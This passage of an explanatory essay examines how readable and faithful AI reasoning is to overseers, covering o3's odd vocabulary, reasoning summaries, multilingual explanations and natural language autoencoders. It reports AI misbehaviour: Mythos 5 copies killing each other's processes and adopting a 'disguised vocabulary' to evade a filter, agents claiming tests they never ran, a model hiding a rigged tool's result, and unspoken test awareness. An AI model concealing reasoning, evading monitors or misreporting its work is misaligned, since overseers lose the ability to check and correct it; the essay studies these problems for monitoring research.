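There is some evidence that this happens. Bronson Schoen, a co-author of the paper that 1a3orn's o3 examples come from, cited a passage from a Meta paper in the comments on the post. Meta's researchers observed that gibberish usually earns lower rewards and so declines early in training, but can increase later, especially in long programming tasks, when training reinforces some gibberish attempts that happened to succeed.

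A model's recent text strongly influences what it writes next, so a stretch of filler might help it abandon an approach that isn't working and start fresh. One o3 transcript fits this idea. After repeating "vantage", "escalate" and "disclaim" more than ten times, the model writes "Ok I'm going insane" and returns to the question it has to answer.

People worry most that the strange wording hides something, but the o3 examples offer little evidence of this. The word "marinade" is about 8,300 times as common in o3's reasoning on science puzzles as in ordinary text, and about 6,900 times as common in its reasoning during alignment tests. If the model were using the word to hide something, we would expect it to be more common in the alignment tests than in the science puzzles.

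Anthropic did observe one case of models trying to conceal their reasoning. A setup mistake put several copies of Mythos 5 in the same workspace while they were solving maths problems, and they began shutting down one another's processes. They wrongly believed that a filter was reading their reasoning and reacting to certain keywords, and some decided to use a "disguised vocabulary". The accident was rare, but it shows that a model can change its wording because it thinks something is reading its chain of thought.

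### Human shorthand or shifting meanings?

The blogger who drew up the six explanations later argued that most strange reasoning is human in origin. The argument rests largely on DeepSeek V3.2, which DeepSeek trained with a penalty for long chains of thought. On logic puzzles about the order of events named after animals, the model starts in nearly complete sentences, then drops verbs, spaces and finally letters. This looks like the start of a compressed private language.

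The model's abbreviations don't save tokens. "Dog" and "Fish" are one token each, but the abbreviations "Dg" and "Fs" are two each. One passage of shorthand took 92 tokens, and the same passage with the words written out took 89. The model appears to be imitating how people abbreviate when they take notes in a hurry, rather than inventing a language to save tokens.

The occasional Chinese supports this. In one chain the model wrote 也不知到, which is meaningless, where 也不知道 ("also don't know") would fit. The final characters, 到 and 道, are both pronounced *dào*, so someone typing Chinese by sound could easily choose the wrong one. The model doesn't type, so it presumably learned this error from human writing.

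Schoen replied that the concern is that familiar words gradually change their meaning when training rewards only results, and that nobody was predicting a new language from nothing. Schoen and colleagues had looked at reasoning that o3 wrote before its safety training, and found terms acquiring new uses. The endless repetition seemed to come mostly from the safety training, in which OpenAI trained the model directly on examples of reasoning. If so, the repetition, which is o3's most noticeable oddity, is a poor guide to what training for correct answers does on its own.

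Schoen also doubted that other models' readable reasoning shows what happens by default. Developers may have pushed it toward ordinary English, deliberately or not. DeepSeek, for example, trained R1 on readable examples after finding R1-Zero's reasoning hard to read.

Nostalgebraist answered that o3 is the exception. Reasoning from Gemini, Grok, Qwen, DeepSeek, Kimi and other models is much closer to ordinary English, and some of these models are more capable than o3. If severe drift were the default, some other developer using a simple training recipe should have run into it. Nostalgebraist also asked what evidence could count against Schoen's view if unseen training can explain every readable model. People know something about that training only in o3's case, and there it made the reasoning less readable.

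Nostalgebraist asks a good question, which only the developers can answer, by publishing what they did to their models' reasoning. But the Mythos 5 transcript makes it harder to treat o3 as the only serious case. Mythos 5 belongs to a family of models known for readable reasoning, yet its reasoning drifted far during long attempts at a few kinds of task. The transcript also supports the other side, since its card symbols, arrows and German swearing all come from people.

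The two positions are compatible, because a model can drift toward human shorthand. This is not very reassuring for an overseer, since one person's hurried notes are often unreadable to everyone else.

### Paying for readable reasoning

DeepSeek dealt with R1-Zero's mixture of languages by adding a reward for consistency when it trained R1:

language reward = words in the target language ÷ all words in the chain of thought

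A 1,000-word chain of reasoning that is in English except for 50 Chinese words scores 0.95. DeepSeek tested the reward's effect and reported "a slight degradation in the model's performance", in a passage Jose quotes under 1a3orn's post.

1a3orn takes this small drop in performance as evidence that random drift can't be the full explanation, because discouraging a purely random change shouldn't hurt performance. Some readers go further and infer that the model reasoned better in mixed language. But a penalty on foreign words would also penalise a faithful imitation of a bilingual mathematician's notes, so the drop doesn't show that the model had invented anything.

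The reward is also crude. The sentence about marinade would get the maximum reward because every word in it is English. A developer can use this reward to make reasoning look more uniform without making it easier to follow.

A stricter approach is to reward a model when a reader can check its work. In 2024 Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI tried this with prover-verifier games, using school maths problems. A large model, the prover, wrote solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judged whether they were correct. The prover had to write correct solutions that the verifier would accept in some rounds, and wrong ones that would fool it in others. The verifier then trained on the wrong solutions to get better at spotting them. As training went on, the prover's solutions also became easier for people to check, even when they had little time.

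Training for correctness alone gave more accurate solutions that were harder to check. The researchers called the difference in accuracy a legibility tax. The models are old and the problems were easy, so the size of the tax is weak evidence about current systems. The experiment is still useful because the verifier had to tell correct solutions from persuasive incorrect ones, whereas DeepSeek's reward only counts words.

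Training a chain of thought to look good can also teach a model to leave things out. If Schoen is right about o3, training on examples of good reasoning can produce more nonsense.

Developers sometimes apply this pressure by mistake. Anthropic disclosed that technical errors had exposed Mythos 5's reasoning to supervision in a small fraction of its training. After testing for damage, the company concluded that Mythos 5 was probably harder to monitor than recent Opus models but as easy as the earlier Mythos Preview, or slightly easier. The UK AI Security Institute ran its own tests and expected Mythos 5 to be harder to monitor than other Anthropic models. Neither set of tests can show how much the errors affected monitoring, because nobody trained a copy of the model without them.

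### Readable by whom?

A chain of thought that a leading model can follow may be too difficult for a person or for the cheaper model that has to monitor it. *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* tests this with a measure called transfer utility, which is whether a weaker model can finish a task when given part of a stronger model's reasoning. Asking another model to grade the prose would measure something else, since a grader can give a high grade to reasoning that it could not continue.

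The study covers 85,000 reasoning chains from 12 models on three tasks. The best-performing models ranked lowest, along with the most efficient ones, which reach their answers in the least text. A monitor therefore gets the least help with the best-performing models, where it needs help most, and with the models that are cheapest to run.

Transfer utility also predicted how well weak monitors could verify reasoning, at least when the reasoning consisted of dense steps in maths or logic. The relationship was weaker for reasoning that depended on facts, probably because someone can understand a false claim about a drug without being able to check it.

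A chain of reasoning can be clear and still score low, because a very short chain may give a weak model too little to work with. The result for an overseer is similar to that of prose that is hard to read, but the remedy is to add the missing steps, whereas plainer wording helps with jargon.

The study also looked at openly available reward models, which developers use to score a model's output during training. Their scores did not track transfer utility, so developers can't count on training with them to produce reasoning that weaker readers can use.

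### What shortening takes away

Developers have commercial reasons to shorten reasoning, because every token costs money and takes time. Lewis-Lim and colleagues' experiments suggest that shorter reasoning can become less faithful while remaining monitorable. The models with shortened reasoning mostly still acknowledged influences such as a user's opinion, so a monitor looking for these acknowledgments would have noticed little change. But a model that predicted diabetes kept giving its old explanation after many of its answers had changed.

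These results are consistent because they concern different questions. One sentence in the chain may be enough to show whether the user's opinion affected an answer, but predicting what the model would say about a slightly different patient requires an accurate account of how it weighs the evidence. A developer who checks only the first kind of question could shorten a model's reasoning and lose much of what the text used to reveal without noticing.

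Berman noticed that translators tend to make texts longer, partly by explaining what the author had left obscure. Training for short reasoning has the opposite effect, and hesitations and repeated checks are obvious things to cut. Some of that text is padding, but some may be the only sign that the model was unsure.

### Telling useful strangeness from noise

Before cleaning up an odd passage, a researcher can test what it does, for example by having the model finish the problem from three versions of its reasoning: the original, one with the passage rewritten in plain English, and one with the passage replaced by unrelated text of the same length.

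- If accuracy stays the same with the unrelated text, the answer didn't depend on what the passage said.
- If accuracy falls with the unrelated text but holds up with the plain English, the passage was useful and its content can be translated.
- If accuracy falls with both, the rewriting may have lost something that the model was using.

Keeping the length the same avoids one weakness of Jose's experiment, where the model had less text to work from. The other weakness remains, because any rewritten passage is unfamiliar to the model. A fair test would also rewrite some ordinary passages to measure how much damage rewriting does by itself.

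The card puzzle would probably give the second result. If the guess about the spare spaces is right, "this plan needs four spaces and there are only three" keeps the point and leaves out only the skulls. The sentence about marinade would probably give the first result, though nobody knows for certain. The same test could help with verbalizers, whose prose can also get worse during training.

Dense text can still contain the important content. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 maths and physics questions with only a few known solution methods. When the model answered correctly, another model searched its reasoning for one of those methods, and found one about as often as it did with earlier Claude models. So the extra jargon did not displace the main ideas, at least on problems like these and for a reader as capable as the searching model.

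Besides accuracy, overseers care about whether they can search a model's reasoning. Replacing "watchers" with "people" would probably not change any of o3's answers. But "watchers" recurs, so an overseer could search for it to find other places where the reasoning is about who might be checking. If an editor wrote "people" in one chain, "users" in another and "reviewers" in a third, each sentence would read better, but the search would find nothing. For the same reason, Berman objected to translators who rendered an author's recurring words inconsistently.

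## What is lost when reasoning is summarized?

When the companies behind the leading models show users only a summary of a chain of thought, they make a much larger edit than changing one odd word.

Anthropic's documentation covers its newest models. OpenAI's *Reasoning models* uses GPT-5.5 as its example, and the version of Google's developer guide on Gemini's thinking covers models up to Gemini 3.8, so neither covers its own company's latest release.

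| Company | What users can see | Reason given | The original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | A summary, which newer models leave out unless the developer asks for it | "preventing misuse" | Customers get an encrypted copy |
| OpenAI | A summary, if the developer asks for it | "For safety" | Customers can get an encrypted copy |
| Google | A summary, if the developer asks for it | Summaries give insight into the model's thinking | Customers get an encrypted copy |

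Customers can't read the encrypted copy, but they send it back later in the conversation so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. All three companies charge for the full reasoning, so a customer can work out roughly how long the original was, but not what the summary left out. Asking the model may not help either, because Anthropic says several Claude models may refuse to write out their internal reasoning in the answer.

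Access to Claude's full thinking used to be wider. Anthropic's *extended thinking*, an older version of its documentation, states that Claude Sonnet 3.7 returned its full thinking, and that customers who needed the same from Claude 4 models could in rare cases ask the sales team. AWS's *Extended thinking* told customers using Claude through Amazon's cloud service to ask their account team.

Sometimes there is no summary. Google's *Gemini の思考*, the Japanese edition of its guide, warns developers that some kinds of thought, such as images, may have no text summary. A reply in a thread on OpenAI's forum, *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, acknowledged that o3 sometimes returned none, particularly when the request gave the model tools. A model with tools can take actions as well as write text, so an overseer has more to check.

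Even specialists can mistake a summary for the original. *When the Chain Breaks* (2026) and *Beyond Training* (2026) each compare what the companies disclose, and both list full reasoning as available to developers who use Claude, which Anthropic's documentation contradicts. The mistake is easy to make because the summary arrives in a field called "thinking", and Anthropic's sample begins "Let me break this down." The summarizing model writes "I" on behalf of a different model, whose words it has replaced. This encourages the same illusion that Venuti complained of in fluent translations.

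### Why summarize at all?

The best argument for summaries is that the full reasoning can be too long to read. OpenAI's models may write from a few hundred to tens of thousands of reasoning tokens. Twenty thousand tokens of English are about 15,000 words, which take roughly an hour to read. Few users would spend that long checking one answer. *When the Chain Breaks* adds that summaries limit the leakage of sensitive material.

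When OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in 2024, it cited "competitive advantage" as one reason for hiding the raw reasoning. In *Notes on OpenAI's new o1 chain-of-thought models*, Willison took this to mean that OpenAI did not want other models to train on the reasoning it had paid to develop. Willison, who builds software with these models, called the decision "a big step backwards" because it hid key details of how a model had handled a prompt.

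Not every developer has made that choice. DeepSeek, Qwen and Mistral return the raw reasoning of their models, according to *When the Chain Breaks*.

Hiding the raw reasoning from customers might even help keep it informative. A company that showed them all of it would be tempted to train the model to write presentable reasoning that leaves things out. If customers see a summary instead, the company can polish the summary while its own monitors read the original. But everyone outside the company then has to trust those monitors.

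Whether a summary is good enough depends on its purpose, as Vermeer argued about translations. A user who wants to know that the model has understood the question needs little detail. But Google advises developers who get an unexpected result to "carefully analyze Gemini's thought summaries" to see how the model reached its conclusion. For that purpose, the summary has to include the model's mistakes and wrong turns.

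### A refund bug in two summaries

The following example is constructed. A model is trying to find out why a piece of accounting software reports too high a total, and its raw trace reads:

> The monthly total comes out too high. Is it adding tax twice? I checked the tax function, and it adds tax only once. The problem may be refunds, then. The table probably stores them as positive numbers, but I haven't looked. The test file gives 4,180 as the right total, and I get 4,180 if I subtract refunds instead of adding them, so I'll go with that. One refund has an earlier date than its order, though, which is odd. It could be time zones or bad data, but I don't know. I'll leave it for now.

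A fluent summary might be:

> The monthly total was too high because the program was adding refunds, which the table stores as positive numbers, instead of subtracting them. I corrected the calculation, and the total is now 4,180, as expected.

A close summary might be:

> The model ruled out doubled tax by checking the function. It guessed, without checking, that the table stores refunds as positive numbers. It chose to subtract them because that gives 4,180, the total in the test file. It did not explain why one refund has an earlier date than its order.

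The summaries are 42 and 44 words long, so the fluent one did not lose more because it had less room.

| In the trace | Fluent summary | Close summary | Berman's tendency behind the loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| An abandoned route (tax) | Missing | Kept | Rationalization |
| A guess (how the table stores refunds) | Turned into a fact | Kept as a guess | Clarification |
| A hint that the model used (the total in the test file) | Turned into a confirmation | Kept as the reason for the fix | Destruction of underlying networks |
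| A leftover doubt (the date) | Missing | Kept, without the two possible causes | Clarification, loosely |

The first two losses match Berman's list most closely. The fluent summary makes an untidy search look direct and turns a "probably" into a definite claim. The hint fits the list less obviously. In the trace, the repeated figure of 4,180 connects the fix to the test file. The fluent summary uses the figure only once and never mentions the file, so the connection is lost. Berman has no category for leaving out a whole thought, as the summary does with the doubt. The closest is clarification, because the reader gets a settled account of something the model had left open.

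An overseer who read the fluent summary would probably approve the fix. The close summary gives them reason to hesitate, because it shows that nobody has looked at the table and that the main evidence for the fix is that it produces the number the test requires. The model might have found the bug, or just a change that happens to work for one month.

Summaries can also add material. In an example from OpenAI's documentation, a developer asks for the capital of France. The answer is six words long, but the reasoning summary has more than 70, including a remark that it "might be nice to add just a hint of that charm" and a note to avoid "extra fluff". This looks like Berman's expansion, but only OpenAI can tell whether the summarizer padded the reasoning or the original reasoning was that long.

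### What has been measured

Anthropic states that summarization "preserves the key ideas" of Claude's thinking, but its documentation includes no measurement of this. The fluent summary of the refund bug would fit that description, because it keeps the idea of subtracting refunds. Nobody appears to have published how often any company's summaries drop guesses, hints, doubts or abandoned approaches. The companies could count these omissions, since they have both the original reasoning and the summaries.

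Outsiders seldom have both the original reasoning and its summary. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) recovered some of the hidden reasoning and found that compressed, strange-looking text was widespread in GPT models.

Experiments on open models suggest how much could depend on the summary. In *Why Models Know But Don't Say*, Young (2026) gave 12 open models multiple-choice questions with misleading hints, much as Chen and colleagues had done with Claude and R1. In 10,506 cases, a model chose the wrong answer that the hint pointed to. Young searched both the chain of thought and the final answer in these cases for words related to the hint.

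| | Answer mentions the hint | Answer does not |
|---|---|---|
| Chain mentions the hint | 32.4% | 55.4% |
| Chain does not | 0.5% | 11.8% |

Someone who read only the answers would find the hint in about 33% of these cases, compared with about 88% for someone who also read the chains. For someone who read the answers and summaries, the figure would fall somewhere in between, depending on what the summarizer kept.

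How often the hint appeared in the chain but not the answer varied widely by model and also depended on the kind of hint. In the 819 cases where OpenAI's larger gpt-oss model followed the hint, 93% of the chains mentioned it and none of the answers did. For Qwen3.5-27B, the hint appeared only in the chain in just 19.6% of cases. Models usually acknowledged the hint in both the chain and the answer when it was a professor's opinion, but when it involved leaked or unauthorized information, it appeared only in the chain in 62.7% of cases.

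The 88% is probably too high. Young counted any chain that contained a word such as "source", "pattern" or "evaluation", depending on the hint, and a long chain could easily contain one of these for another reason. The count would also miss paraphrases, which would lower the figure. Young cites a companion study in which the choice of scoring method alone changed measured faithfulness by up to 30 percentage points. The difference between chains and answers is large enough that it would probably remain after correcting for these errors, but the exact figures may change.

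A researcher who ran the same experiment on a model with hidden reasoning would have a further problem. If the summary didn't mention the hint, the researcher couldn't tell whether the model never wrote about it or the summarizer left it out. Any honesty score would therefore measure the model and its summarizer together.

Training a model to reason more briefly can cause losses similar to those from summarizing its reasoning. In one of the models that Lewis-Lim and colleagues trained this way, a monitor judged that the chain ignored the hint in 40% of responses, up from 6% before the training. In another, cases where the chain kept the hint but presented it as agreeing with a conclusion the model had reached by itself rose from 11% to 37%. One chain included "Colleagues correctly identify osteosarcoma" as an aside, when the colleagues' opinion was the hint. The words "as expected" in the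 fluent summary of the refund bug similarly present the test file as confirming a conclusion the model had reached by itself. Monitoring generally suffered more when training had shortened the chains more, which is a reason to be wary of very short summaries too.

A summarizer might also alter claims that conflict with its own position. *Emergent Unfaithfulness* (2026) tested how accurately models report what documents claim. A Claude Sonnet model reported claims faithfully 99% of the time when the document supported the model's position, but only 66.7% of the time when the claim conflicted with it. When asked to reason first, the model reported conflicting claims faithfully only 10.3% of the time. It often presented the source as a parody or a thought experiment. These results may not carry over to a company's summarizer, which has its own instructions and summarizes chains of thought rather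 than documents. But overseers would want an accurate report of a chain even if it contained claims that conflicted with the summarizer's position.

### Explanations in another language

Many organizations also translate what they summarize. *Lost in Interpretation* (Banerjee, Jha and colleagues, 2026) describes a bank customer who writes in Hindi that a payment has left their account but has not arrived. A model reporting this to support staff in English sometimes writes only that the transaction failed. Staff reading this would not know that the money had left the customer's account.

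The researchers tested whether asking for an explanation in English makes it less faithful. They used two small open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama3.1-8B, and three tasks: deciding whether one sentence follows from another, checking a claim against a text, and recognizing hate speech. They translated English test questions into Chinese, Hindi, Arabic and Bengali. For each question, the model gave an answer, copied the words from the input that it presented as evidence, and wrote an explanation. They asked for the explanation in either the input language or English. The copied words stayed in the input language either way, so the researchers could compare them directly.

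They scored the copied words in three ways:

- Comprehensiveness is the share of cases in which hiding the words changes the model's answer. A high score means that the answer depended on them.
- Sufficiency is the share of cases in which the model gives the same answer from those words alone.
- Span agreement is the overlap with the words that people chose as evidence, or 2 × shared words ÷ (model's words + people's words). If the model copies four words, people chose six, and three are the same, the score is 6 ÷ 10, or 0.6.

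The table gives Qwen's results for Hindi, with the score for Hindi explanations first and for English explanations second.

| Task | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency | Span agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does one sentence follow from another? | 0.719 → 0.461 | 0.253 → 0.387 | 0.417 → 0.467 |
| Does the text support the claim? | 0.579 → 0.101 | 0.334 → 0.612 | 0.197 → 0.243 |
| Is this hate speech? | 0.616 → 0.567 | 0.312 → 0.361 | 0.354 → 0.290 |

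Comprehensiveness fell and sufficiency rose in all 24 combinations of task, language and model. The fall in comprehensiveness was statistically significant in 19 of them. The models were about as accurate as before, so they had not become worse at understanding the questions. They picked evidence that made a neat case for the answer, but the answer depended less on that evidence.

In one example, the Hindi input says that it was raining, so a woman took an umbrella and left the house. The model had to decide whether it follows that she used an umbrella because of the rain. Its Hindi explanation cited both the rain and her taking the umbrella, and hiding these words changed its answer. When it explained itself in English, the explanation was smooth and the answer was right, but it cited only the rain, and hiding the words about rain did not change the answer.

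Even if English explanations generally cite fewer words, as this one did, that probably doesn't explain both results. Hiding fewer words would change fewer answers, but fewer words should also be less likely to support the answer by themselves, which would lower the sufficiency scores, and those scores went up.

Span agreement rose in six of the eight combinations for each of the first two tasks. In a smaller test, bilingual readers tended to find explanations with higher span agreement more convincing (a correlation of 0.67). So English explanations were often more plausible but less faithful, which Jacovi and Goldberg had warned could happen. For hate speech, span agreement rose in only four of eight combinations. In a Chinese example, the English explanation described general hostility and left out the slur that had decided the model's answer.

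These are small models reading machine-translated questions, so the size of the effect may be very different in a leading model, but its direction is still informative. The models copied out their evidence before writing any explanation, so the request for English affected which evidence they cited as well as how they described it. Putting the explanation first made little difference, and rewording the prompts did not remove the effect. Banerjee and colleagues recommend testing explanations in the language of the input, and treating English ones as summaries for communication rather than records of how the model decided.

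### When models report on their own work

After an AI agent spends hours on a task, the user often reads only the agent's account of what it did. Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5 includes several accounts with unsupported claims among its examples of how the model falls short of human researchers. In one, Claude said it had tested its work from end to end when it had not. In another, it reported that a software release was healthy without checking enough, and in a third it concluded from a test it never ran that it had found a security problem.

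An overseer can catch mistakes like these without seeing the chain of thought, because the agent's commands and their results are usually on record. If an agent claims to have run a test, the record should contain it. It is harder to check why the agent stopped testing, or whether it had doubts that it didn't mention.

A model may also write its report with a grader in mind. Anthropic found that Mythos 5 reasoned about being graded at significant rates, sometimes without putting this into words. A model that expects a grade has a reason to make unfinished work sound finished, so an overseer should be especially careful with a report that mentions no problems after a long and difficult task.

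Users may not even receive the model's report in its own words. Recent Claude models can write short progress updates to the user between tool uses. Anthropic shows the user a summary of each update, normally a sentence or two, and returns the full text to the model. With the setting that displays all summaries, these updates look the same as summaries of reasoning, so the user can't tell whether a line comes from the reasoning behind the model's next action or from a message the model wrote for them.

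## Can a model's internal states be translated directly into prose?

When a coding agent reports that its tests passed, an overseer can look for the tests in the record, but there is no readable record of what happened inside the model. A verbalizer gives an account of what happened there without relying on anything the model wrote.

It is hard to know whether the English is right. Human translators sometimes check a translation by asking someone else to translate it back. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) uses the same idea as a training method. In a natural language autoencoder, or NLA, a second model is trained to rebuild the activation from the verbalizer's description. If the rebuilt numbers resemble the originals, the description must have carried information about them. Andreas and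 colleagues had scored translations of machine messages by the beliefs they gave a listener, but an NLA's score depends only on how closely the numbers match.

### The round trip

An NLA starts from copies of one language model. The target is the model under study, and it stays as it is. The other two copies are the verbalizer, which writes, and the reconstructor, which reads. A training step goes like this:

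1. The target reads some text, and the researchers record its activation at one token and one layer, about two-thirds of the way through the model. They rescale the list of numbers to a standard length.
2. They insert the list into the verbalizer's prompt, where the numbers for a word would normally go. The verbalizer writes four or five short passages about it, without seeing the text or the target's output.
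3. The reconstructor, which has only the layers up to the one under study, reads the passages and produces a list of numbers of its own.
4. Training adjusts both models to bring the two lists closer together.

If *h* is the original activation and *ĥ* is the rebuilt one, the loss is

L = the average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

where ‖h − ĥ‖² is the sum of the squared differences between the two lists. The researchers report it as the fraction of variance explained, or FVE:

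FVE = 1 − L ÷ (the average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here *h̄* is the average of all the activations. A reconstructor that outputs *h̄* for every description has an FVE of 0, and a perfect one has an FVE of 1. If outputting the average gives an error of 0.5 and the reconstruction gives an error of 0.15, the FVE is 1 − 0.15 ÷ 0.5, or 0.7.

The reconstructor learns directly from its errors, while the verbalizer is trained with reinforcement learning. In the open-model version, the verbalizer writes several descriptions of the same activation, and training favours the ones from which the reconstructor most accurately reconstructed the activation.

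### Where the English comes from

The loss does not require the text to be in English, or even to have anything to do with the activation. In early experiments, some runs produced garbled text while the FVE went up.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore gave both models a warm start. They cut off ordinary texts at random points and asked Claude Opus 4.5 to describe what a language model "must be 'thinking about'" there. Claude saw the text but not the activations, so its answers were educated guesses. The verbalizer learned to produce these guesses from the matching activations, and the reconstructor learned to produce the activations from the guesses. This alone gave an FVE of 0.3 to 0.4. Reinforcement learning then raised it to between 0.6 and 0.8 for Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6. During this stage, a penalty discouraged the verbalizer from moving far from the way it wrote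 after the warm start.

Before the verbalizer was trained with rewards, it learned from Claude's guesses, which were short paragraphs with bold topic headings. It kept this style through the later training, so a description with four topics doesn't show that the activation has four parts. The researchers acknowledge that this warm start introduces unknown biases, which they did not study carefully.

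The text an NLA starts from can also affect what its descriptions say. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) cites an experiment in which Zhang and Turner started an NLA on deliberately implausible descriptions. It reached an FVE of 0.68, against 0.70 for an ordinary NLA, but judges found only 0.7% of its claims plausible. The ordinary NLA's figure was also low, at 7.6%.

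### More informative and worse written

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used five tests with known answers to measure how much a reader could learn from the descriptions. Scores rose with FVE for all three Claude models, though some gains were small. For example, the score for Opus 4.6's descriptions rose from 83% to 86% on a test that involved classifying the text.

The writing got steadily worse over the same training. A description of Opus 4.6 composing a couplet about a rabbit contains the phrase "it's what he'd eat it". The researchers were not surprised, since they had not rewarded good writing.

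They then paraphrased finished descriptions, shuffled their parts or translated them into French, and gave the new versions to the reconstructor. These changes lowered the FVE only a little, and the drop did not grow as training went on. This is good evidence that the two models were not passing information through a code hidden in the exact wording, because such a code would be unlikely to survive translation.

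Rewriting for coherence had a much larger effect. The editor, another language model, removed claims that contradicted each other, and the FVE dropped substantially. Compressing the description to two or three sentences had a similar effect. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues point out that both edits remove information, so a drop was to be expected. The result is still important for an overseer, because the contradictions that made the text harder to read also gave the reconstructor information about the activation.

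An example in *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) suggests how that could happen. The target, a Qwen model, had processed a text in which Jonn Hart is the stage name of a singer whose real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The verbalizer's description gave the real name as Kristopher Ellis, then the last name as Scott Gellell, then the full name as Tracy Ellzell.

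All three names are wrong, but "Gellell" and "Ellzell" look like near misses for "Grizzell". The activation may have held only a rough trace of the name, and three wrong guesses may have conveyed it better than one would have. An editor who cared about coherence would keep only one of them. "His real name is Kristopher Ellis" is clear, but readers would lose the signs of error and uncertainty that the conflicting names gave them.

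This is another example of what Berman calls clarification, but here the increase in the reconstructor's error measures the loss. When translators settle an ambiguity in Arlt, they can argue about whether anything was lost.

### Do false claims increase with training?

In Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' tests on Claude models, verbalizers made false claims about the text at a substantial rate that stayed roughly flat during training. But when Lek and colleagues repeated the training on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects both increased as reconstruction improved. An index combining the two correlated with FVE at between 0.78 and 0.96, depending on the model.

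The studies may disagree partly because they used different models and because Lek and colleagues counted both claims that the text contradicted and claims that it did not support. Lek and colleagues also checked four NLAs that Anthropic had released for open models.

| Target model | Questions about the text answered correctly from the description | Right continuation chosen out of ten | Claims unsupported or contradicted by the text |
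|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 79.4% | 98.0% | 92.6% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 84.7% | 96.6% | 83.1% |
| Gemma-3-27B | 85.7% | 98.2% | 76.3% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 82.7% | 99.0% | 76.4% |

A description can be useful even when it is unreliable. If it mentions a singer's stage name and gives three invented real names, a reader can still answer most questions about the topic and guess that a name comes next.

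In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) tried penalizing false claims in an NLA for a small Qwen model. When they applied the penalty throughout training, false claims became rarer, apparently because the descriptions became vague. For example, one text announced an event for students of Korean, with Cornell gift cards as a prize. The ordinary verbalizer placed the event at Berkeley and at Loyola in Chicago. The penalized one avoided such errors but gave the reader very little information, writing "likely university setting involving students or program involvement".

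Applying the penalty only briefly worked better. The researchers trained without it for 500 rounds, then with it for 50. Accuracy improved substantially and the text became only slightly vaguer, but the verbalizer got worse at detecting concepts they had inserted into the target.

Lek and colleagues changed the reward instead. They show that the usual loss can fail to reward true but partial information. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point up, down, left or right, and a description rules out up and down. Left and right still average to zero, so the reconstructor's best single guess has the same expected loss as before. In general, the lowest expected loss is 2 − 2‖μ‖, where μ is the average of the activations that remain possible, so narrowing the possibilities lowers the loss only if it increases ‖μ‖.

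Their alternative, Flow-NLA, adds noise to the activation and has the reconstructor remove it using the description. A description that rules out up and down can now help, because the noisy activation alone might have suggested up. On all three models, Flow-NLA kept much of the gain in information, with fewer writing defects and less growth in unsupported claims. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had accidentally found a hint of this when informal experiments with a simpler reward produced much better writing at the same FVE. So better reconstruction probably doesn't require writing as bad as the first NLAs produced.

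### Themes and details

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues ran the Opus 4.6 verbalizer on ordinary texts and had another model check each claim it made. Claims about themes held up more often than claims about details, so readers have more reason to believe them. For a text on Korean historical records, a description might correctly identify the subject but name a source that the text never mentions.

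Claims that recurred at several nearby tokens were also more likely to be true. Deleting a true claim hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference was too noisy to help much in judging any single claim.

All of this concerns claims about the text, which anyone with the text can check without a verbalizer. The researchers apply the same rules of thumb to claims about the model's reasoning, but say they have not measured how well they work there. Themes may well be more reliable than details in both cases, but "the model plans to deceive" is a theme, and an overseer would need more than a rule of thumb before acting on it.

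### The calculator that returned 492

One case from the audit of Opus 4.6 shows how the researchers obtained better evidence. A user gave the model a simple arithmetic problem whose answer is 491 and asked it to use a tool that runs code. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. The model told the user that the answer was 491 without mentioning that the tool had returned 492.

The answer was right, but the report of what the tool had done was misleading. Nobody could tell from the transcript alone whether the model had overlooked the tool's result, distrusted it or decided to conceal it.

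The verbalizer's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 before calling the tool, then went back to that stored answer instead of using the tool's. The descriptions also mentioned deception and an awareness that something was incorrect, but only at the token where the model misreported the answer. The researchers took this to mean that the model had registered the discrepancy, not that it had planned to deceive anyone.

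They then checked the story with an attribution graph, the kind of feature tracing that had shown how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds. Features for numbers ending in 91 were active while the model was still reading the problem, so it had indeed calculated the answer early. When it wrote its reply, it drew on both its own answer and the tool's result, but more on its own.

The graph confirms the main claim but corrects a detail. The descriptions slightly simplified the computation by presenting the stored answer as replacing the tool's result, whereas the graph shows that both influenced the output and the stored answer had the stronger influence. The graph traced only where 491 came from, so the interpretation about deception still depends on the verbalizer and the researchers' judgment.

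Researchers can also check a description by editing it and seeing whether the target's behaviour changes. In a toy experiment, the user asks Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but a line of code in the model's instructions rewards even ones. The model almost always gives an even number without mentioning the reward. The researchers changed "rewarded" to "penalized" in the verbalizer's descriptions and ran the original and edited versions through the reconstructor. When they added the difference between the two outputs to the model's activations, it gave odd numbers more often.

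Fraser-Taliente and colleagues conclude that the description captured what the model believed about the reward. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* offers a weaker reading: the model may simply respond as it would to a prompt stating that even numbers are penalized, because the difference contains the content of the edit. If so, the experiment shows that the state affects the choice but leaves open whether "belief" is the right word for it. The original behaviour was also fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through Anthropic's public service.

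### Suspicions the model does not mention

Developers test a model in invented situations, and the results are less informative if the model behaves well because it suspects a test. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used the Opus 4.6 verbalizer to look for suspicions the model never put into words. They took 50 random tokens from each transcript, described the activation at each one, and flagged the transcript if any description treated the situation as an evaluation.

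They flagged more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations. On 7 of those 10, no transcript contained such a suspicion in the model's own words. In Anthropic's summary of the work, the rate was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It was below 1% in real conversations that users had agreed to let Anthropic use for training.

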